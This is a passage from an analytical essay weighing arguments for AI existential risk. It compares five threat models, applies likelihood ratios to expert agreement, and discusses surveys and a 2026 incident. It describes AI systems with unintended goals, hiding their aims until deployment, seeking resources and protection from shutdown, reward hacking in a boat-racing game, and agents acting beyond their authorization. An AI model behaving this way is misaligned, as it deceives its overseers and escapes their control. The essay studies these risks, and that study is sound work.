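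Another reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't refute it. Someone can be right to avoid a bottle marked "poison" without knowing what the poison does. This holds in the model, where no ratio is below 1, so at worst the onlooker learns nothing from the agreement and keeps her prior. Any argument she has checked herself keeps the weight she gave it.

### Losing an argument and keeping the conclusion

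The justification drift that Garfinkel worried about is easier to judge from the details. In 2019 Adamczewski, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described how the arguments for working on AI risk had changed. Early ones, especially those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, combined the alignment problem with the assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. The jump explained three things:

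- how a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else
- why people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error
- why a system with bad goals might behave well until it was too late to stop it

Christiano and Katja Grace later argued for a danger that doesn't require the jump, in which badly aligned systems spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their influence. Others also dropped the alignment problem and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. According to Adamczewski, people had generally argued for these newer concerns in less detail, and the last three dangers are rarely existential in scale. He also found it unclear which arguments actually motivate people.

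Ngo noticed similar changes and suggested three possible explanations. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, come to disagree with them and developed their own. The original proponents might have changed their minds. Or the arguments might have stayed the same while the emphasis shifted. He thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Someone objected that an important field would also see some of these changes. Ngo replied that he had found more of them than he expected, and that this might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

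A likelihood ratio can account for both points. Suppose the arguments would change this much 60% of the time if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, which lowers a 5% prior that the danger is real to 3.8%.

Under the first explanation, a single argument could also produce a misleading variety of threat models. Suppose the sudden-jump argument brings 100 people into the field. Sixty of them later reject it, of whom 40 leave and 20 stay with new arguments. A survey would then find 60 worried people, 20 of whom have a different threat model from the other 40. This would look like agreement reached by separate routes, but all 60 joined because of one argument that most of the people it attracted now reject.

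Defenders of the early arguments say that the field started with a rough picture and has been filling it in, as a young science does. In that picture, people build AI systems more powerful than themselves, cannot easily make sure that the systems' goals match their own, and cannot stop the systems if the goals differ. On this view, a sudden jump in capability is one reason the goals might be hard to check, and a gradual loss of human influence is a different way for the same problem to end badly.

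This is a good defence of Omar, who keeps the rough picture and changes the details. It doesn't cover Lena, who worries about systems that do what their owners want, but her concern may not be new. One commenter on Adamczewski's account thought that there must have been people in 2010 who mainly feared misuse, and that the community had since grown to include them. The defence also doesn't excuse writers who presented the rough picture as an almost complete argument, because they were more confident than it allowed. If progress turns out to be gradual, the sudden jump was a false premise, and adding detail can't fix that.

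### Optimists also agree by different routes

The research group AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Rohin Shah, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave, four researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default". Shah later summarized the conversations and found that all four agreed on three points. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought a sudden jump unlikely. They expected the problem to become easier as people learned more about powerful systems. And they expected the machine learning community to try to fix it once the evidence was clearer.

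Their reasons differed:

- Christiano listed many ways in which the argument for disaster could fail, gave each a decent probability, and noted that one would be enough.
- Shah argued that nobody wants to build AI with bad goals, and that researchers will see problems in advance and solve them.
- Hanson argued that progress in most fields is gradual, and expected powerful AI to take something like centuries.
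- Gleave doubted that an AI system with no resources or legal protection could defeat all of humanity.

They also disagreed with one another. Shah, for example, gave a rough 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's estimate of centuries.

A pessimist could therefore charge these optimists with sharing a general faith that people will muddle through. Shah comes close to admitting this. He wrote that most of his optimism came from broad considerations, namely that researchers would not ignore warning signs and that the arguments for AI risk are not watertight, and that his more specific disagreements with pessimists contributed little. If relying on something general discredits pessimists, it should discredit Shah too. It seems better to say that it discredits neither, because how people have handled past problems is evidence, even for someone who can't say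 how they will handle this one.

The interviews are weak evidence of convergence, though, because AI Impacts picked the four for their optimism. "Optimist" is also relative here. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 10% if longtermists (people who give priority to the long-term future) did nothing more about it. If a serious risk means one above 5%, Shah accepted the headline conclusion, and Christiano probably did too. Either could appear on a list of people who agree that AI is dangerous or on a list of people who agree that it will probably be fine.

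### Telling an outlook from evidence

The most direct test of this charge is whether a person's confidence falls when someone refutes her argument. Shah's answers suggest that his would change. He put the chance of doom at about 10% overall but at 70% if there is a sudden jump, though he was very unsure of the second figure. These estimates are consistent only if he gave a sudden jump a probability of at most about 14%, since 0.14 × 0.70 is already about 10%. New evidence for a sudden jump should therefore have made him much more worried.

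Suppose an onlooker thinks there is an even chance that Ruth's belief comes from an outlook. A critic then refutes Ruth's argument. If she relies on evidence, there is a 70% chance that she becomes noticeably less worried, and if she relies on an outlook, the chance is 20%. If her worry falls, the probability of an outlook drops from 50% to 22%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 73%. In the model of agreement above, whatever Ruth concludes next about AI would have a likelihood ratio of 3.1 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. (The argument that she has just lost is worth nothing in either case.)

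Ruth might also have a good reason to stay worried. The critic may have refuted an unimportant step, or Ruth may have general evidence that doesn't depend on her threat model.

It also helps if people say in advance what would change their minds, as Christiano did in his interview. He expected to change his mind mainly because of evidence from more powerful systems, for instance if one behaved well until it had a chance to turn on people, and then did so without causing a catastrophe.

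A related sign is whether a person's estimate ever moves against their outlook. In the discussion of Eliot's chapter, one worried commenter said that large language models had made him somewhat more optimistic, and that newer training on long tasks had made him more concerned. Someone with a fixed outlook would tend to find every development alarming, which is also a mistake in probability. If Ruth's estimate is 40% and she knows that tomorrow's news will raise it whatever happens, she should already have raised it.

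The same tests should apply to optimists. Barnett and colleagues argue that people can make AI safe by releasing systems, observing problems and fixing them, and point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Anyone reassured by that record should become less confident if later models prove harder to control.

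## How independent the main AI threat models are

Two people with entirely different outlooks may still rely on the same doubtful assumption. Shared assumptions are easier to check for than shared attitudes, because anyone can compare the premises of published arguments.

### Five threat models and what they need

The best-known threat model is takeover by a misaligned AI far more capable than people, which Ruth expects and Yudkowsky and Soares predict. It requires AI systems to have goals their developers did not intend. Bales and colleagues describe two ways training could produce such goals. Developers can reward the wrong thing, as when a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning. A system can also learn a goal that is useful only in training. One trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick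 up shields, and kept doing so where there were no monsters. A far more capable system with a misplaced goal might seek money, computers and protection from being switched off. Its developers might still deploy it because it had behaved well in tests.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without a sudden jump in capability or AI systems coordinating to seek power, and that the economy might boom throughout. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on human labour. If AI becomes a better substitute for that labour, companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on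 influencing politics and culture, so each change makes the others harder to resist.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes smaller harms that accumulate and weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse. In her 2040 scenario, which involves no superintelligence, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people distrust their institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

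The other two threat models concern people who use AI to do harm, and Bales (2025) discusses both in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He also co-wrote the review of takeover arguments. In the first threat model, AI could advise a group that wants a biological weapon but lacks the expertise to make one, which is close to what Lena fears. In the second, a small group could use AI to seize power and keep it, with the help of autonomous weapons and constant surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would be new, because even autocrats have so far needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight for them.

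The table shows which premises each threat model needs. "Helps" means that the premise makes the catastrophe more likely but isn't necessary for it.

| Threat model | Very high capability | AI with its own goals | Rapid progress | Wide delegation of authority | Institutions fail to correct course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | yes, far beyond human | yes | in some versions | helps | yes |
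| Gradual disempowerment | yes, better than people at most work | no | helps | yes | yes |
| Accumulating harms | no | no | helps | helps | yes |
| Weapons that kill very many people | in one field only | no | helps | no | yes |
| Seizure of power by a small group | yes, able to replace soldiers and officials | no, it must obey | helps | yes, to AI the group controls | yes |

Only the failure of institutions has a plain "yes" in every row, and at this level of generality it says very little. Any preventable disaster that happens is one that nobody prevented. The reasons for failure differ a lot:

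- In a takeover, people may not notice the danger until it is too late, because the system hides its aims.
- In gradual disempowerment, people may notice, but anyone who holds back loses to competitors.
- When harms accumulate, institutions are exhausted and nobody trusts them.
- With weapons, it may be enough to miss one group once.
- When a small group seizes power, it may already run the institutions that should stop it.

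Evidence that governments are competent would affect the five threat models differently. A government that handles emergencies well might stop a blackout from turning into a collapse but still do nothing about a slow transfer of decisions to machines.

Capability is the more substantive shared premise, but the threat models require different levels of it. If AI never became much more than an expert adviser on biology, Lena could still be right about weapons, but Ruth could not be right about takeover. A very large number of less capable systems might also manage a takeover, which would lower the requirement somewhat. A critic who argues that AI will never far exceed human ability therefore answers Ruth but leaves the other threat models mostly intact. To answer all five, the critic would have to argue that AI will not become capable enough to do serious damage in any of these ways.

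Only takeover requires AI with goals of its own, though Omar's version of gradual loss of control comes close, since he expects AI systems to optimize for targets that differ from what people want. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every AI system could do exactly what its owner asks, and people could still lose control because companies ask for profit and states ask for advantage over other states. They conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not enough. Someone who suspects that the case for AI risk depends on misaligned goals can therefore learn more from their argument than from Omar's.

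### Threat models that work against each other

AI takeover and seizure of power by a small group rest on opposite assumptions about whether AI systems will obey people. A group that wants to rule through AI soldiers and officials needs them to follow orders, while takeover requires AI systems that don't. Nobody knows yet whether developers will learn to control very capable systems, so neither threat can be ruled out. But as developers get better at controlling them, the risk shifts from takeover to seizure of power by the people giving the orders.

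The conflict between gradual disempowerment and accumulating harms is less obvious. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires an economy rich and stable enough to keep building and running AI systems. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in blackouts and war, which would shut many of those systems down. Similarly, weak governments are part of the problem in her scenario, but a small group that seizes power needs a strong government. Bales includes both weak and strong states in his account and notices the tension. He replies that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state until a coup becomes possible, after which the new rulers would strengthen it.

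Other pairs reinforce each other. Bales argues that an AI takeover is more plausible in a society already in crisis. If people had handed most decisions to AI systems, the systems could seize the rest with much less ability, and a divided society would be worse at stopping them. He adds that this provides no "independent argument for takeover". He is right, because his argument still relies on the usual reasons for thinking that AI systems would seek power, and the crisis only makes it easier for them to succeed. Someone who rejects those reasons has no more cause to expect a takeover during a crisis than at any other time.

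### Does Bales make Kasirzadeh's case more robust?

Bales uses "polycrisis" to mean a set of harms that interact and together do more damage than they would separately. Kasirzadeh describes something similar. Bales notes the similarity in a footnote, where he says that the two papers complement each other because they frame the problem differently and cite different evidence, and that this makes the case for taking such threat models seriously more robust.

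In the table, though, both accounts belong in the same row, because both depend on AI in wide use, several kinds of harm at once, harms that make one another worse, and institutions that can't cope. Both lists of harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, biological weapons and unemployment.

Kasirzadeh and Bales use different evidence. Kasirzadeh relies on systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance spreads through connected parts, and on an imagined scenario set in 2040. Bales relies more on history and social science. He cites research linking inequality to political unrest, the way COVID left British hospitals with little spare capacity, and work on disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters wear a community down. A reader who finds the 2040 scenario too elaborate can drop it and still reach a similar conclusion from Bales's evidence. Economists made the same kind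 of gain when they replaced Krugman's "iceberg" assumption about transport costs, in which part of a shipment melts away on the journey.

But neither account tests the assumption that the harms mostly make one another worse. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce the other harms, but he deliberately sets such possibilities aside to explore how things could go badly wrong.

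A similar point is central to Jedlička's (2026) critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He says they consider only feedback that makes things worse, and assume AI will keep advancing while society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path could branch or reverse. The critique is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk has dips for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their wealth to weaken any resistance, but they argue only that opposition could fail and don't show that it would.

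If Jedlička is right, his objection also counts against Bales, whom he does not target, and all three accounts share a doubtful premise that a heading like "institutions fail" hides. Bales's remark still holds because he wants to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study. Two accounts with different evidence support that claim better than one would, but less than two unrelated arguments would. Bales had also read Kasirzadeh's paper, so the two did not reach the idea independently.

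The number of threat models also depends on how they are classified. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accumulating disruptions and gradual disempowerment as one category, "gradual loss of control", and classifies it as unintentional. That label fits Kulveit and colleagues' account better than Kasirzadeh's scenario, which includes terrorists and a deliberate attack on power grids. This classification reduces the five threat models to four but doesn't change the premises people would have to defend.

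### What worried people rely on

Published threat models may not be what convinces most people. AI Impacts tried to collect the arguments that do in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Here they are, sorted by the threat model they support most directly.

| Threat model | Arguments on the list |
|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Competent AI agents will have goals that conflict with human welfare. AI will be like a second species with superior abilities. |
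| Gradual disempowerment | AI will make better decisions than people, so people will leave most decisions to it. AI will intensify harmful competition. |
| Accumulating harms | None |
| Weapons | AI will speed up dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. |
| Seizure of power by a small group | People with much more power may choose futures that others consider catastrophic. |
| No particular one | Events will move too fast for people to control. Nobody understands how AI systems work. AI will have very large impacts. Experts take the risk seriously. |

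*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* warns that the arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms, as the two takeover arguments seem to. The argument from expert opinion may repeat the others in a different way. It cites the median member of several expert groups, who often gives extinction or a similar loss of control a substantial probability, for example 0.4% to 5%. If the experts based their figures on the other nine arguments, a reader who has already weighed those nine should not also give expert opinion full weight.

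The list's 20 endorsements come from only 13 people, because Carlsmith and Ngo each appear three times and Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Bostrom each appear twice. The overlap is a good sign in one respect, since these five people accept several arguments rather than rejecting each other's reasons. But treating the endorsements as 20 supporters counts some people's judgement two or three times.

In an online discussion of the list of ten arguments, one participant wanted to ask readers what probability of catastrophe they would give if they had seen only one of the arguments. They decided against asking for likelihood ratios because the ratios of the ten arguments are not conditionally independent, which is a good reason not to multiply them. The proposed question has a problem too, since someone who answers "5%" ten times may only be repeating her prior. Another participant was concerned about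 AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained that concern very well. The concern could reflect good general evidence or only a vague sense of danger.

Field's survey suggests that many concerned experts have not studied the takeover argument closely. He asked respondents about instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. Most versions of the takeover argument depend on it. In his detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (In his abstract, he instead reports that only 21% had heard of it.) Since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, if the same people answered both questions, at least 40% must have agreed without really knowing the term. Some of them may have known the idea by another name, because 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for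 self-preservation and control.

Field also found two opposed worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, we can always switch them off, and others overstate catastrophic risks. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect AI systems to try to preserve themselves and to think researchers should worry.

These beliefs go together naturally if takeover is the only danger. But Lena's weapon-makers want a controllable tool, and a small group could use one to seize power. Someone who is sure that AI will remain a tool has a reason to dismiss takeover, but should perhaps worry more about the last row of the table. So either Field's respondents were thinking of takeover when they read "catastrophic risks", or a general attitude to AI influenced all their answers. His data can't show which. He also counts correlations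 as low as 0.25 as links between beliefs.

The safety researchers in the survey were much more worried than the other respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. But there were very few of them, probably seven, since all nine averages that Field reports for the group are multiples of one seventh. Most had also taken part in the same fellowship programme, so their agreement could easily have a common cause.

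Koçak and colleagues looked for the exact points where AI optimists and pessimists disagree. They used language models to divide what podcast guests said about AI into five kinds of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Two models did this separately, and a third checked their answers against the source and produced a final version. The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic argument from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of these pairs.

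Within each such pair, the models looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. The table compares how common each kind of premise was with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

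LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AI systems could make other systems' failures recoverable.

Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by mechanism. The most common pessimistic one, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in only 14 arguments by 12 speakers, while the podcast contained 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, so the pessimists did not all rely on the same mechanism. The optimists' replies varied too. In ten arguments, speakers denied that there is a credible near-term path to superintelligence, which would count against takeover and, if AI stalled early enough, against most of the other threat models.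 In six, speakers said that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do existential harm, because people design it and it does not evolve, an objection that applies only to takeover.

Some caution is needed with these results. For three quarters of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check the later judgements about where two speakers disagree. Speakers may also give a podcast audience different reasons from those that convinced them.

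### What evidence from 2026 changes

New evidence can reduce disagreement about capability forecasts. In Field's survey, published in 2025, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so the assumption that it is close enough to worry about was not settled in the way that wave optics is for the two microscopes. What AI systems have done since then is relevant evidence for anyone who still thinks AGI is too far away to worry about.

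When AI systems succeed at harder tasks, most of the threat models become more likely together. Suppose someone considers four levels that AI might eventually reach and gives them these invented probabilities:

- 20% that it stays too weak for any of the five catastrophes
- 30% that it becomes strong enough for weapons and accumulating harms
- 30% that it also becomes strong enough for gradual disempowerment and seizure of power by a small group
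- 20% that it becomes strong enough for takeover as well

Suppose also that each catastrophe has a 10% chance if AI is strong enough for it, independently of the others. We then learn of a new result that had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of occurring, depending on which of the four levels is correct. This changes the probabilities of the levels to 8%, 24%, 36% and 32%.

| Catastrophe | Before the result | After the result |
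|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 8% | 9.2% |
| Accumulating harms | 8% | 9.2% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5% | 6.8% |
| Seizure of power by a small group | 5% | 6.8% |
| Takeover | 2% | 3.2% |
| At least one of these | 24.2% | 30.0% |

All five estimates rise, and the estimate for takeover rises by the largest factor because takeover needs the most capability. But the result is one piece of evidence, so an onlooker who has seen it should not count it again when Ruth, Omar and Lena all become more worried in response. The result does not change the estimates of someone who was already certain that AI would reach the highest level.

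Incidents in which AI systems misbehave support the different threat models less evenly. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which AI agents acted outside their authorization. Such an incident bears most directly on takeover, because it shows that developers don't fully control their systems. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power for themselves. An agent could exceed its authority while pursuing the task it was given, much as the boat in the racing game kept collecting the points its designers had chosen to reward.

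The same incident has less to do with the other threat models. It adds one more kind of accident to the accumulating harms model. It hardly affects the weapons model, since a group that wants a biological weapon mostly needs good advice. Its effect on gradual disempowerment depends largely on how companies respond. That model becomes less likely if they grow more reluctant to give AI systems authority, but if they see the danger and delegate anyway because their competitors do, they are behaving as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

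The incident is a setback for a small group that hopes to rule through AI, because AI that ignores orders is dangerous to whoever commands it. Evidence for AI takeover can therefore lower the risk that people use AI to seize power. Suppose there is an even chance that developers learn to make very capable AI obedient. If they don't, there is a 20% chance of AI takeover. If they do, there is a 12% chance that a small group seizes power. The initial risks are then 10% and 6%, or 16% in total. The table shows how they change after evidence that is twice as probable under one of these assumptions as under the other.

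| | Takeover | Seizure of power by a small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| Evidence that AI is hard to control | 13.3% | 4% | 17.3% |
| Evidence that AI is easy to control | 6.7% | 8% | 14.7% |

Two people who drew opposite lessons from an incident would differ by a factor of two about takeover and still nearly agree about the total. Having different threat models makes the headline conclusion more secure in one way, because being wrong about obedience has less effect on the total for someone who accepts both. But the agreement provides no evidence of danger, since the 20% and the 12% were assumed from the start. Someone who put both figures at 1% would get a total of 1% whatever the incident showed.

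The response to an incident can matter as much as the incident. If companies restrict their agents, and keep doing so even when a competitor doesn't restrict its own, that is evidence of the opposition that Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out. Those restrictions are less reassuring about AI takeover, because a more capable system might not get caught. If governments respond by putting the most powerful systems under the control of a few officials, they may reduce the risk from misaligned AI but make it easier for a small group to seize power.
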